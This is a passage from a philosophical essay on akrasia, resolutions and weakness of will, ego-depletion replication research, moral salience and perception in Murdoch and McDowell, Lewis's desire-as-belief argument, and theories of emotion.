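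Exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, gives no such reversal. Here the value of a reward is A × δ^D, where δ is 1 minus the discount rate. If the earlier reward is D days away, the later one is worth

(100 × δ^(D+3)) / (50 × δ^D) = 2δ³

times as much. D has dropped out, so the comparison is the same every day. With δ at 0.9 the later reward is worth 1.46 times as much as the earlier one, and the person waits. With δ at 0.7 it is worth 0.69 times as much, so she takes the earlier reward, and she would have said so on day 0. She is impatient, but she doesn't change her mind. Ainslie points out that any other curve that isn't a straight line will sometimes produce reversals, and that a trader could exploit someone who has them by repeatedly buying from her when her valuation is low.

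Experimenters first found reversals of this kind in rats and pigeons, but people show them too. Many would take $50 now over $100 in a year, but almost everyone prefers $100 in six years to $50 in five years.

Socrates said that pleasures look larger when they are near, and he was describing a misjudgement. Ainslie's curve also gives near rewards more weight, but a hyperbolic discounter doesn't have to misjudge anything. On day 10 she wants the 50 even though she knows that 100 is more.

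This model fits the student well and explains why she might give her phone and car keys to a flatmate on Monday. It fits Sam poorly, because he says while he is drinking that it would be best to abstain. It also doesn't settle which of the student's preferences we should side with. On Monday she would call her Friday self weak, but by Friday she might call her Monday self a prig. Most of us side with her Monday preference, and we may be right. But the formula only gives her two rankings and when she has them, so to say that we are right we need some view about what is good for her.

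### Intentions

Handing over the keys works by removing an option. More often, people decide what they will do and expect to stick to it. Michael Bratman, who told the story of Sam, argues that a decision gives a person an intention, and that intentions are a third kind of attitude alongside beliefs and desires.

Suppose the nurse is thinking of swapping shifts on Friday. She can want to swap and also want not to, indefinitely. Once she intends to swap, the question is settled unless something reopens it. She has to work out how to do it, so she asks a colleague and arranges for someone to collect her son. She also stops considering plans that conflict with the swap. She can sensibly want both to work on Friday and to be at her sister's party that night, but it would be irrational to intend to do both if she knows she can't.

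Bratman argues that we have intentions because we lack the time and attention to work out the best thing to do at each moment, and because other people need to know in advance what we are going to do. Richard Holton, who develops this idea in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, adds that we often choose without judging that our choice is best. We may be indifferent between the options, think that they can't be compared, or not have time to find out which is best.

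Intending to swap is more stable than wanting most to swap and believing that one will, which is how a defender of the belief-preference model could define it. If a slightly better arrangement turns up on Thursday, someone who merely acts on her strongest desire will switch to it at once. A person with a plan will usually keep to it, since her colleague and her babysitter have already made plans around hers. An economist could try to add the effort of rethinking to the payoffs, as economists did with Simon's satisficing, but Savage's worry about including the effort of thinking would apply here too.

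Intentions seem to be partly a remedy for an agent's limitations. An agent who could recalculate everything instantly and without effort would have much less use for them. She might still need them when two options are equally good and other people have to know which one she will take.

### Giving up a resolution

A resolution is an intention that someone forms because she expects to be tempted. Holton describes it as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let later desires stop her. He defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the desires that the person formed it to defeat, and so distinguishes it from akrasia. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) stresses that Holton only counts revisions that the person should not have made. Someone who has resolved to run every morning and then breaks her ankle isn't weak-willed if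 she stays in bed.

Weakness of will, in Holton's sense, and akrasia can each occur without the other. The nurse resolves at the start of her shift to look in on every patient before she goes home. Eight hours later she is exhausted, persuades herself that the last patient is probably fine, concludes that it is better to leave, and leaves. She is weak-willed but not akratic, because she does what she now thinks best. Her colleague drives to work every morning although he believes he ought to cycle. He is akratic, but he isn't weak-willed because he has never resolved to cycle.

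The first case favors Holton's account. Because the nurse has changed her mind, she is not akratic, as McIntyre pointed out, but she is still weak-willed by Holton's definition.

He also claimed that his definition captures what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will and that akrasia is a philosopher's invention. *What in the world is weakness of will?* calls that claim rash, since how people use a phrase is an empirical matter, but keeps the distinction between weakness of will and akrasia. The two failures usually occur together, because people who drop their resolutions too easily typically also act against their judgement.

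*Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) draws on Aristotle to argue that akrasia is still the central failure. On this view we make resolutions to deal with our akrasia, so dropping one is a secondary failure, a failed attempt at a cure. That seems right about resolutions to give up smoking, but it fits less well when the resolution didn't involve a judgement about what is best. Someone who can't decide between visiting her aunt and visiting an old friend might resolve to see her aunt, then stay at home when it starts to rain, telling herself that either visit can wait. She has been feeble, but she needn't have been fighting akrasia when she made the resolution.

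A harder problem for Holton is that keeping a resolution can look irrational. The nurse at the end of her shift has just concluded that leaving is better. If she sticks to her resolution and checks, she acts against her present judgement. By Davidson's standard that makes her irrational, and strength of will would then be a kind of akrasia.

Holton answers that she should not have reopened the question. He thinks that temptation often works by shifting a person's judgement, and that a judgement corrupted in this way can't help her resist. If she goes to the patient's bed out of habit, without reconsidering whether it is worth it, she never forms the judgement that leaving is better. She has good reason not to reconsider, because she thinks less clearly after eight hours than she did at the start.

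I think this is a good defence of a policy -

 and a weaker defence of each act that falls under it. The policy protects her from bad second thoughts, but it also protects her from good ones. Nomy Arpaly's Emily was right to leave her chemistry doctorate. If she had resolved on the first day to finish it, a stronger will would have kept her there. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, examines people who are strong-willed in acting against their own best judgement, and questions the habit of treating weakness of will as simply a vice. Strength of will is only as good as the resolution it serves.

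### What keeps a resolution in place

Ainslie thinks we can explain resistance to temptation without a third attitude. Suppose the choice between 50 and 100 recurs every ten days, and the person sees today's choice as a sign of what she will do on the next three occasions. On day 9, if she considers only the current choice, the earlier reward is worth 25 to her and the later one 20. If she adds up the rewards from all four choices, the earlier ones are worth 33.0 and the later ones 33.5, so she waits. In experiments, people and animals have chosen less impulsively when they chose for a whole series at once.

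The same sum shows that this can easily fail. On day 10 the four earlier rewards are worth 58.5 and the four later ones 39.3, so she gives in after all, unless she expects a much longer series or made the choice irrevocable the day before. She can also tell herself that today is an exception and doesn't predict her later choices.

In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie argues that a good theory of self-control has to explain how people can pay full attention to a temptation and still resist it on the basis of their current prospects. He objects to theories that add a separate source of strength, and to theories in which people stop considering the tempting option just before they choose. Holton relies on something like both, since he thinks that people keep their resolutions by not reconsidering them, and that this takes willpower, which he compares to a muscle that tires.

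The muscle comparison comes from psychology. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next, an effect they called ego depletion. FORRT's *Ego Depletion* describes their first experiment, which randomly assigned participants to a condition with chocolate and biscuits, one with radishes, or one with no food. Those who had to eat radishes and leave the chocolate alone then gave up sooner on a frustrating puzzle. More than 200 later studies reported similar effects, and the average effect in a meta-analysis was medium-sized.

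Then other meta-analysts found signs of bias in the published studies. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* reports a joint test by 23 laboratories on 2,141 people, using a method registered in advance, that found no depletion effect. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the task was a poor test. In a reply quoted in Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, they said they had approved the task under time pressure, and they promised their own replication with better procedures.

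Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) later ran a project of that kind with 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories, reported in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. The groups differed by only 0.06 of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant. The data were four times as likely under no effect as under an effect of about the size they had expected, 0.30. When they included the participants their rules had excluded, the difference was 0.08, which was significant but still tiny. The difference was larger among people who reported more fatigue, but this finding was exploratory.

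This is strong evidence against the laboratory effect, particularly because one of the effect's main defenders led the second project. It also removes much of the support for Holton's view that willpower works like a muscle. But it doesn't show that a nurse has as much self-control after eight hours on a ward as at the start, because a short laboratory task is very different from a shift.

### Why rank temperance above continence?

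Everyone discussed so far in this section has a desire to resist. Aristotle's temperate person doesn't, and he ranks her above the continent person, whose appetites are bad even though she resists them. He also thinks that what someone enjoys is evidence of her character. A person who abstains and is glad to is temperate, while one who abstains and hates it is not. (John McDowell goes further and says that for a temperate person the attractions of the wrong act don't count as reasons at all, which he calls silencing.)

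The opposite intuition is also strong. Take two guests at a party who both refuse wine. One is a recovering alcoholic who has wanted a drink all evening, and the other has never much liked the taste. Most people would give the first guest more credit.

Foot's distinction between difficult circumstances and flaws of character applies here too, and "Virtues and Vices" makes it more precise by discussing an example from Kant. Kant imagined a man who helps others from duty alone, and thought his act had a special worth. Foot disagreed, because sympathy is part of the virtue of charity and someone without it has less of the virtue. But Kant had also said that the man's mind was clouded by a sorrow of his own, and Foot accepted that this kind of difficulty does call for greater virtue. A "circumstance" in Foot's sense can therefore be a state of mind, such as grief, as long as it isn't a defect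 of character.

A craving left over from an addiction is probably more like grief than like greed. If so, Foot can agree that the first guest showed great virtue in refusing the wine. She could add that we can admire how somebody copes without thinking their condition is the best one to be in, and the guest would presumably be glad to lose the craving. The second guest isn't a good example of temperance either. Aristotle's temperate person enjoys food and drink in the right amounts, and he had a separate word, usually translated as "insensibility", for people who hardly enjoy them at all.

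Foot also held that virtues are corrective, each one addressing a point where people tend to be tempted or to lack motivation. On this view, temperance is a virtue because people often want pleasures they shouldn't pursue. This makes temperance look like a remedy for a limitation, as continence is. An agent who could never be tempted would not need to become temperate. But for people, who can be tempted, temperance is a better remedy than continence, because a temperate person has lost the wrong desires and doesn't have to fight them every day.

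### Temptation in everyday life

Psychologists have recently found something that sounds like Aristotle's ranking. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) gave pocket devices to 205 adults in and around Würzburg, most of them students. The devices signalled seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants reported any desire they had felt in the last half hour, how strong it was, how much it conflicted with their goals, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. This method, called experience sampling, produced 7,827 reports of desires.

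About half of the desires didn't conflict with anything. Participants acted on 70% of the desires they didn't resist and 17% of those they tried to resist. Even when they tried to resist desires they rated "irresistible", they acted on only about 26%, which should make us cautious about calling a strong desire a compulsion. But these figures may overstate how often they succeeded, because people who have just resisted a desire successfully are probably more likely to remember trying.

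When participants were very drunk, resisting a desire lowered the rate of acting on it only from 66% to 55%. Yet they reported more conflict with their goals than sober participants did. This fits poorly with Aristotle's comparison of the akratic person to a drunk who has lost access to what he knows.

Hofmann and colleagues had also measured each person's general self-control with a questionnaire. High scorers had just as many desires as low scorers, but weaker ones, and each extra point on the five-point self-control scale went with 0.16 less conflict on a scale from 0 to 4. People one standard deviation above the average in self-control resisted 35% of the time, compared with 42% for those one standard deviation below, and were no more successful when they tried. The researchers had expected that high scorers might resist more often or more successfully.

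Milyavskaya and Inzlicht, in *What's So Great About Self-Control?* (2017), tested whether experiencing temptation and trying to resist it predict people's progress toward their goals. They recruited 159 first-year students at McGill University, who each named four goals for the semester, and collected 2,323 reports of desires over one week. They scored temptation by multiplying the strength of each desire by how much it conflicted with the student's goals. At the end of the semester, 107 of the students reported their progress. Those who had experienced more temptation had made less progress (standardized coefficient −0.50). How hard they had tried to resist made no detectable difference, and a model without that effect fitted the data more than 23 times better.

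The result about temptation is tentative. Its 95% confidence interval, −0.98 to −0.02, only just excludes zero. A third of the students had dropped out, and the rest rated themselves. Students also did no better on the goals for which they felt less temptation than on their other goals. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht acknowledge that some other difference between people might explain the result.

The link between self-control and weaker conflict has held up better. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, Friese and colleagues, 2026) pooled four datasets with 559 people and 32,049 observations, although one of the four came from the McGill students. People with high self-control reported weaker conflicts between their desires and their goals, and weaker conflict went with better mood. They were also more likely to act on desires that caused no conflict. In this they resemble Aristotle's temperate person, who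 enjoys harmless pleasures, more than the popular picture of a disciplined ascetic. But the finding about conflict-free desires came mostly from two of the datasets, and in the other two the effect was smaller and not significant.

The evidence supports part of Aristotle's view, since people who score high on self-control aren't mostly people who win hard struggles. But this doesn't show that they are temperate, because people can have few struggles for many reasons. Someone may have weak appetites or good habits, or she may take a different street home because she knows she can't walk past the bakery without going in. Taking the other street is sensible, but it makes her continent at best. Wenzel and colleagues say that their data can't separate avoidance from habit or planning, and that people high in self-control may simply care less about pleasure.

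One explanation would be closer to temperance. Milyavskaya, Inzlicht and colleagues found in *Saying "No" to Temptation* (2015) that people who pursue a goal because they want to do better by being tempted less, rather than by controlling themselves more. Someone who actually wants to be healthy may find cake less attractive. But wanting a goal wholeheartedly doesn't make it a good goal.

Aristotle's vicious person has no inner conflict either, and Hofmann and colleagues' sample may have included a few people somewhat like him. Participants with a strong sense of entitlement reported less conflict about their desires. Independent raters judged those desires to be slightly more problematic, though that correlation fell just short of significance. For people high in self-control, the raters agreed that the desires were less of a problem. So a low conflict score can mean that someone wants the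 right things or that she sees no reason not to have whatever she wants, and we can only tell which by asking whether her desires and goals are good.

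## Salience, or what an agent notices

The nurses who struggled with the wish to go home all knew that they had a patient to check. Another nurse walked past the patient's bed without noticing that his breathing had changed. She had no temptation to resist and no judgement to act against, because it never occurred to her to check on him. Many virtue ethicists regard this kind of inattention as a failure of character. They claim that much of virtue lies in seeing a situation correctly before weighing what to do.

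Philosophers use "salience" in two senses. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell (2016), in *Virtue and Salience*, call a feature salient to someone if it draws her attention involuntarily. In a picture of a fruit bowl that is black and white except for one yellow banana, the banana is salient to most people. What stands out depends on the person, so a parent may find her own child's crying more salient than another child's. John McDowell uses the word more strictly, for a fact that someone sees as her reason to act, so a car alarm is usually salient only in the first sense.

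### Seeing someone justly

The best-known example comes from *The Idea of Perfection* (The Yale Review, 1964), by the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch. A mother, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, pert, noisy and juvenile, but hides this and always behaves beautifully towards her. Later M admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she sees D as spontaneous rather than undignified, and refreshingly simple rather than vulgar. Murdoch lets us suppose that D has emigrated or died in the meantime, so that the change is entirely in M's mind.

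M acts the same way throughout, so an economist who infers preferences from choices would record no change. Someone who treats preferences as judgements can say more, since M now has different beliefs about D and would describe her differently if asked. Murdoch thinks this still leaves out M's effort, because it could be true that M would now describe D differently even if nothing had happened in her mind in between. But M has been doing something worthwhile, which Murdoch calls attention, a word she borrowed from Simone Weil for a just and loving gaze at an individual.

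Murdoch thought that by the time people face an important choice, the way they have looked at things for years has already mostly settled it. "I can only choose within the world I can see," she wrote, and she thought that someone who attended properly would have no choices left to make. She was arguing against a picture of moral choice as a visit to a shop, where the customer surveys the goods objectively and then picks one. The belief-preference model looks a lot like that picture.

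M might be deceiving herself about D, since it is more pleasant to think that her son has married well. Murdoch admits this and stipulates that M's motives were justice and love. Her example shows that learning to see someone can be a moral achievement, but it gives us no way to distinguish that achievement from wishful thinking. One test would be whether M, on remembering that D was spiteful to a waiter, took it into account, as a just person would, or explained it away.

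Most failures to notice are more ordinary. In "Moral Perception and Particularity" (1991), Lawrence Blum describes John and Joan sitting on a subway train while a woman with full shopping bags stands nearby. They both see her, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. In another of Blum's cases, Theresa manages Julio, who has a painful leg condition. She knows about it but can't appreciate what working in pain means for him. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell discuss a third case of Blum's, in which a taxi drives past a black woman and her daughter and stops for Tim, a white man, who gets in with relief.

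A defender of the belief-preference model can reply that John lacks Joan's belief that the woman is uncomfortable. That seems right about John, but the same reply doesn't fit Theresa, who would readily agree that Julio is in pain. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell's discussion of modesty separates salience from belief more clearly. Julia Driver had argued that modest people must underestimate themselves. Against this, they describe Bob, who knows on good authority that he is the best physicist in the world but never thinks about it. A boastful physicist could have the same belief about himself. They also imagine a demon who will destroy the world unless Claire, a modest woman, assesses her own abilities accurately. Claire could review the evidence, answer correctly and return to thinking about other things without becoming any less modest.

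What people notice also affects what they are trying to achieve. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that for Aristotle something can serve an end either as a means to it, as a cloak is a means to keeping warm, or as part of the end itself. A nurse who wants to look after her patients well often has to work out what that would consist of for this patient tonight, not just how to achieve it. Wiggins used the term "situational appreciation" for the ability to see which features of a situation matter to a decision like hers.

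### McDowell's argument

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) used these ideas to argue against the Humean view that a motive always needs a separate desire. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation calls for it, and does so *because* it calls for it, unlike a lioness defending her cubs by instinct. So she must have a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which is a kind of knowledge.
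2. What she notices is her whole reason for acting. If she also needed an incentive, such as a good reputation, her act would not express kindness.
3. So her sensitivity explains her conduct. A virtue is the state that explains virtuous conduct, so virtue is this sensitivity.
4. Nobody could write down what she knows as a set of rules. However subtle the code was, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong.
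5. We therefore can't divide her state of mind into a general principle, which a Humean could reclassify as a desire, and a plain fact about the situation.
6. So we don't have to add an independent desire to explain what she does.

Suppose someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends and her awareness that this friend needs comforting explain what she does, and a Humean can agree with that. But McDowell points out that the same concern and awareness would also explain the conduct of someone who went to her friend while thinking that she shouldn't. The virtuous person has other concerns too, and some other fact, such as a promise to the host, might have led her to act on one of those instead. To understand why this concern moved her, we have to know that she saw her friend's trouble as the salient fact. A fixed ranking of her concerns would also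 explain it, but step 4 rules that out.

McDowell accepts that virtuous people have desires, and he counts a person's whole conception of how to live as a state of desire. But he argues that nobody could understand the virtuous person's desire without grasping how she sees particular situations, whereas hunger makes sense to anyone, whatever their outlook. He concludes that this desire can't be the separate ingredient that the Humean wants to add.

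Much of the argument depends on step 4, and McDowell spends more time answering an objection to it than supporting it. The objection is that people who aren't following a rule can't be acting consistently or rationally. He responds with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who adds 2 each time until he reaches 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. Nothing the pupil had written up to 1000 ruled this out. McDowell infers that even in arithmetic, our confidence that people will go on in the same way rests on a shared sense of what counts as the same, not on a rule operating mechanically in their heads. If he is right, kindness can be rational without a formula, though there could still be a formula for it.

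Even people who believe in moral rules need an account of salience, because a rule against breaking promises is useless to someone who doesn't notice that she is about to break a promise. Vaccarino Bremner finds one in Kant's "reflective judgment", which picks out the particulars that matter and can lead a person to revise her principles. Tsu is closer to McDowell and argues that rules play no essential part in moral perception.

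### Silencing and outweighing

McDowell also claims that what the virtuous person sees as salient "silences" considerations on the other side. Vigani (2019), in *Virtuous Construal*, explains this with a man who drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing and a woman behind him who returns it. She may have seen the money as a reason to keep the bill, but one outweighed by a stronger reason to return it. The consideration was silenced if she knew what a hundred dollars would buy but didn't treat this as any reason to keep someone else's money. She would then be puzzled if a friend suggested keeping the bill.

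McDowell thinks only silencing can preserve Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence. If a brave person counted the danger as a reason to run away, we would expect her to feel an inclination to run as strong as that reason. She would then differ from a continent person only in degree. He explains akrasia similarly, saying that a contrary desire clouds the akratic person's view of the situation.

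This seems to conflict with the cases of Austin and Sam, who were both clearheaded. McDowell accepts that clearheaded people can ignore what they judge to be the better reason. But he thinks such people never saw the situation as a virtuous person would, because she would have seen nothing on the other side to tempt her. The trouble with this answer is that no one could describe a counterexample if a perception counts as complete only when the person acts on it.

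Jeffrey Seidman objects to silencing with a story about a shopkeeper who can save the business that supports his family only by acting dishonestly. McDowell holds that nothing a person gives up for the sake of virtue is a genuine loss. But if losing the shop is no loss to the shopkeeper, it is unclear why he has worked so hard to keep it open. Vigani replies that silencing affects only the shopkeeper's reasoning about what to do. The prospect of closing gives him no reason to cheat, but he still has good reason to mourn the shop, and perhaps to be angry with the developer who ruined him.

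This makes silencing much more believable but less distinctive. A loss that deserves mourning looks like something with weight, and an opponent can say that honesty outweighs it every time. The two views still differ about whether the shopkeeper feels any pull towards cheating. McDowell also concedes in a note that whether courage requires facing a risk depends partly on the size of the risk compared with the importance of what is at stake. A brave person doesn't run into a burning house to rescue a hat. So some comparison comes first, and the risk stops counting only once it is clear that she has to face it. A belief-preference theorist could accept that as a description of how people feel after deliberating.

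Vicious people may experience silencing too. Vigani explains salience through what psychologists call construal, in which a person picks out some features of a situation, interprets them and categorizes the situation. The virtuous woman construes the dropped bill as an occasion to help, a thief construes it as an occasion to get richer, and a continent person is attracted to both. The thief's focus is just as clear as the virtuous woman's, and the owner's loss doesn't count for him. So the virtuous woman's view must be good because it is correct.

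### The Humean reply

Humeans can accept most of these examples and explain them by desire. Neil Sinhababu argued in 2009 that desires direct people's attention as well as move them to act. Someone who loves her dog notices when it limps, and Joan notices the standing woman's discomfort because she cares about other people. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell similarly hold that what we find salient reveals what we care about. M looked again because she wanted to be fair to D.

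The Humean can also accept step 4, because people can't always put their desires into rules. Someone may want her living room to look right without being able to say what "right" would be. McDowell replies that we can't make sense of such a desire apart from the person's perceptions of particular cases. But that doesn't show that she has only one state of mind, because two states can both affect what she does even if nobody can describe one without mentioning the other.

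If the desire and the perception were separate, a person should be able to lose one and keep the other. A depressed man may seem to see exactly what his friend needs but feel no urge to provide it. The Humean says he has the perception without the desire. McDowell would have to say he doesn't fully see his friend's need. Neither side has an independent test of what he sees, but I think the Humean account of him is simpler, since the man might describe his friend's need as accurately as anyone.

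David Lewis gave a more formal argument in "Desire as Belief" (1988). His target was the view that wanting something just is believing that it would be good, which would make one state both a belief and a desire. Write V(A) for how much a person wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C for how strongly she believes something. Let G be the proposition that A would be good. The view is then that

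V(A) = C(G)

and that this stays true as her beliefs change. Lewis showed that it conflicts with standard decision theory. A simplified version of the argument has three steps.

1. How much she wants A depends on how good things would be if A were true. So finding out that A *is* true doesn't change V(A).
2. Once she has found out that A is true, her belief in G is C(G|A), her earlier belief in G on the supposition that A is true. If the view still holds then, V(A) = C(G|A).
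3. Therefore C(G) = C(G|A). Whether A is true must never have any bearing, in her mind, on whether A would be good.

Ordinary learning can break that rule. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 1/2 chance that her patient will move to another ward and a 1/2 chance that moving would be good for him, and that she sees no connection between the two. The four combinations each have a probability of 1/4. A reliable colleague tells her that at least one of the two is true. This rules out the combination in which neither is true and leaves the other three with 1/3 each. Her belief that moving would be good is now 2/3, but if she supposes that he moves, it is only 1/2. So she would have to want the move to degree 2/3 and also to degree 1/2.

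Huw Price suggested avoiding the contradiction by setting V(A) = C(G|A) from the start, so that the nurse wants the move to degree 1/2. Lewis replied in 1996 that this amounts to saying that everyone necessarily desires certain outcomes, which is different from saying that people's desires follow their beliefs about what is good. Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit (2004) found another solution. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, then G may be a different proposition after she learns something, and Lewis's proof no longer works.

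Lewis's result shows that the simplest way of making McDowell's view precise fails. It doesn't refute McDowell himself, who never equated the strength of a desire with the strength of a belief. But he also needs to explain what the virtuous person does when she is only 60% sure that her friend is in trouble. A Humean can explain this by multiplying that probability by the strength of her desire to help a friend in trouble.

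### Two models with salience in them

Franz Dietrich and Christian List put salience into choice theory in "A Reason-Based Theory of Rational Choice" (2013). In their model, each option has many properties, but only some of them motivate the agent at a given time. The agent has a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, and she prefers one option to another if its combination of motivating properties ranks higher.

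Dietrich and List derive this from two conditions. The first is that an agent is indifferent between two options if they have the same motivating properties. The second is that her preference between any two options stays the same if she starts to be motivated by a further property that neither has. They prove that, given an assumption about which sets M are possible, the model describes exactly the agents who meet both conditions.

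We can apply this to McDowell's party. The party is pleasant, and a visit would comfort a friend. Suppose the agent ranks options that comfort a friend above pleasant ones, and pleasant ones above options with neither property.

| What motivates the agent | Party | Visit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | Pleasant | Neither | Party |
| Pleasantness and comfort | Pleasant | Comforts friend | Visit |
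| Comfort | Neither | Comforts friend | Visit |

The agent in the first row may know that her friend is in trouble, as Theresa knows about Julio's leg. When her friend's trouble begins to motivate her, she chooses differently, although her beliefs and her ranking of properties stay the same. The model distinguishes outweighing, in the second row, from silencing, in the third, even though both agents visit the friend.

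The third row isn't quite what McDowell means. If the friend offers to meet either in a lovely garden or in a dreary café, an agent motivated only by giving comfort will be indifferent. A virtuous person would surely prefer the garden, because pleasure is silenced only as a reason for staying away. So M has to change with the options. Dietrich and List allow for this in a 2016 paper by letting an agent's motivations depend on the context. But then we need to know why pleasantness drops out in one context and returns in another, and McDowell would again point to the virtuous person's sensitivity.

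Dietrich and List mean their model to cover both boundedly rational and sophisticated agents, and it treats salience as neither an error nor a competence. The model represents what moves an agent but includes no standard for what ought to move her.

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer treat salience as a source of error. In "Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk" (2012), they propose that people give too much weight to the possibilities in which the options' payoffs contrast most sharply. Suppose someone can have $20 for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of $110 and a 90% chance of $8. The gamble pays $18.20 on average, so if she cares only about the average payoff, she should take the $20.

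We can measure the contrast, in a simplified form, by dividing the difference between two payoffs by their sum. If the gamble wins, the contrast is 90/130, or 0.69, and if it loses, the contrast is 12/28, or 0.43. Winning is therefore more salient. Suppose she multiplies the probability of losing, the less salient outcome, by 0.7 and rescales both probabilities so that they add up to 1. The weight on winning rises from 10% to 13.7%, the gamble seems worth about $22, and she takes it. If the multiplier were 1, salience would have no effect and she would choose the $20.

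In this model, salience doesn't affect a fully rational agent, so the theory is about salience in the first sense, the pull on attention. McDowell uses the word for a success, in which the right fact stands out to the person. In Blum's cases, something important may also contrast little with its surroundings. Among several standing passengers, the woman with the shopping bags may hardly stand out, but Joan notices her.

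### Near and distant need

Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond raises the question of how far salience should affect our judgements of people. A passer-by could save the child but would ruin expensive clothes doing so, and almost everyone would think it monstrous to walk on. Yet most people who can afford luxuries could save a distant stranger's life by giving the money to an effective charity instead. If the two cases are alike, most of us seem to be monstrous too.

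Chappell and Yetter-Chappell accept for the sake of argument that people ought to help both a child drowning in front of them and the victims of a distant famine, and that failing to help may even be equally wrong in each case. But they deny that it shows an equally bad character. On their view, a person is blameworthy to the extent that her conduct shows too little concern for others. Nobody can constantly feel the full force of everything she cares about, so a real concern can have little effect until something activates it. Seeing a child drown would activate whatever concern a person had, so someone who still walks on must have very little, while someone who ignores a distant famine may care a good deal more.

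On this account, distance doesn't matter in itself. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell imagine an alien that finds what it reads in magazines as gripping as what happens before its eyes. They think it would show equal ill will by ignoring either. They also distinguish salience from attention. A fundraiser can make people think about the distant poor for a moment, but this usually doesn't rouse their concern as the sight of the child would.

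This explains the difference in our reactions well, but it could also become an excuse. Someone who always changes the channel when a famine is on the news will find famine less salient, and that shouldn't count in her favor. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell accept that a failure to notice can itself show a lack of concern. If Tim doesn't register that the taxi driver passed over a black woman, that is a defect in him, though it would be worse if he noticed and didn't care. Murdoch gives a reason to go further, because she thinks people have slight but continual control over where they look. The more someone's habits have kept distant suffering out of sight, the less its low salience excuses her. Someone who was merely in a hurry, like the seminarians in a well-known experiment, has a better excuse.

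Chappell and Yetter-Chappell aren't sure whether an ideally virtuous person would find distant suffering as salient as suffering nearby, since people can usually do more about what is near. *Overriding virtue* (Chappell 2019) defends abstract benevolence, the disposition to let thoughts about the greater good override the pull of a lesser but more salient need. Many people find this callous. Chappell thinks the reasons to help others are impartial and favor saving many people far away over a few nearby, other things being equal. If so, abstract benevolence resembles continence, because it corrects a pull that is stronger than it ought to be. He recommends it as a virtue for imperfect people, and someone whose attention already followed the greatest need would have nothing to override.

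## Emotion as a source of action and judgement

Chappell recommends abstract benevolence to people whose feelings sometimes need overriding, whereas Aristotle hoped for someone whose feelings would seldom need it. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that people can feel fear, anger, pity and pleasure too much or too little. Virtue includes feeling them at the right times, about the right things, towards the right people, for the right reasons and in the right way. He calls this a mean, but it doesn't always require mild feelings. He points out that if ten pounds of food is too much and two pounds too little, a trainer won't automatically order six, because a champion wrestler needs more than a beginner. Similarly, intense anger may be the right response to great cruelty.

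Feeling the right things is different from controlling what one feels. Suppose a patient has been rude to a nurse all evening. If she is furious but stays polite, she is continent. If she sees that he is frightened and is hardly annoyed, she is closer to Aristotle's ideal. If she watches a colleague mock a confused old man and feels nothing, self-control can't help her, because it can only hold back a feeling she already has. Aristotle thought it foolish not to get angry when one should, whereas the Stoics thought a wise person would be free of such passions.

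The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) describes one standard for whether a feeling is right, called fittingness. Fear is fitting if its object really is dangerous, and anger is fitting if there really has been a slight. An emotion can be useful without being fitting. For example, a customer who has lost his receipt may get a refund by angrily shouting at a clerk who has done nothing wrong. Someone with perfectly consistent preferences could still have unfitting emotions, such as resentment towards people who have not wronged him.

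### Judgement, perception or bodily response

Martha Nussbaum, following the Stoics, holds that emotions are judgements about what matters to us. On this view, to be angry with Tom is to judge that he has wronged you. This explains why we ask people to justify their anger, and why it usually fades when they learn that the supposed wrong never happened.

The theory has more trouble with recalcitrant emotions, which persist against a person's judgement. Many people are afraid of flying although they judge it to be safe. If fear is a judgement, they believe both that flying is dangerous and that it isn't, which seems to misdescribe their problem. Nussbaum replies that the judgement in an emotion can be a wordless acceptance of how things seem, and that people can hold it alongside a contrary judgement. Critics object that she uses the word "judgement" so broadly that the theory becomes trivially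 true.

Other philosophers compare emotions to perceptions. Tappolet argues that when we are afraid, we perceive something as dangerous, much as we see something as blue. A visitor on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon can be afraid while knowing she is safe, just as a pencil in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Ronald de Sousa has a related theory but puts more emphasis on how emotions direct attention.

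Bennett Helm objects that there is something irrational about fearing what one judges to be safe, but nothing irrational about seeing a straight pencil as bent. In *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?*, Benbaji (2012) argues that recalcitrant emotions are more like akratic actions than like illusions. The frightened passenger is then a little like the nurse who goes home, except that the passenger's judgement fails to control a feeling rather than an action.

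William James proposed a third theory in 1884, on which fear is our awareness of our body's reaction to a perceived danger. He concluded that we are afraid because we tremble, not the reverse. Prinz's *Gut Reactions* defends a modern version, on which emotions are perceptions of patterned changes in the body. Prinz added that a racing heart can represent danger because it has the function of occurring when there is danger, though he has since given up that part of the theory.

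How much the belief-preference model leaves out depends on which of these theories is true. If Nussbaum is right, emotions can be classed as beliefs, and an economist can add "Tom wronged me" to an angry person's beliefs. That belief alone may not move the person to act, so the economist could also add a strong desire, as Joel Marks does in a theory that Scarantino describes.

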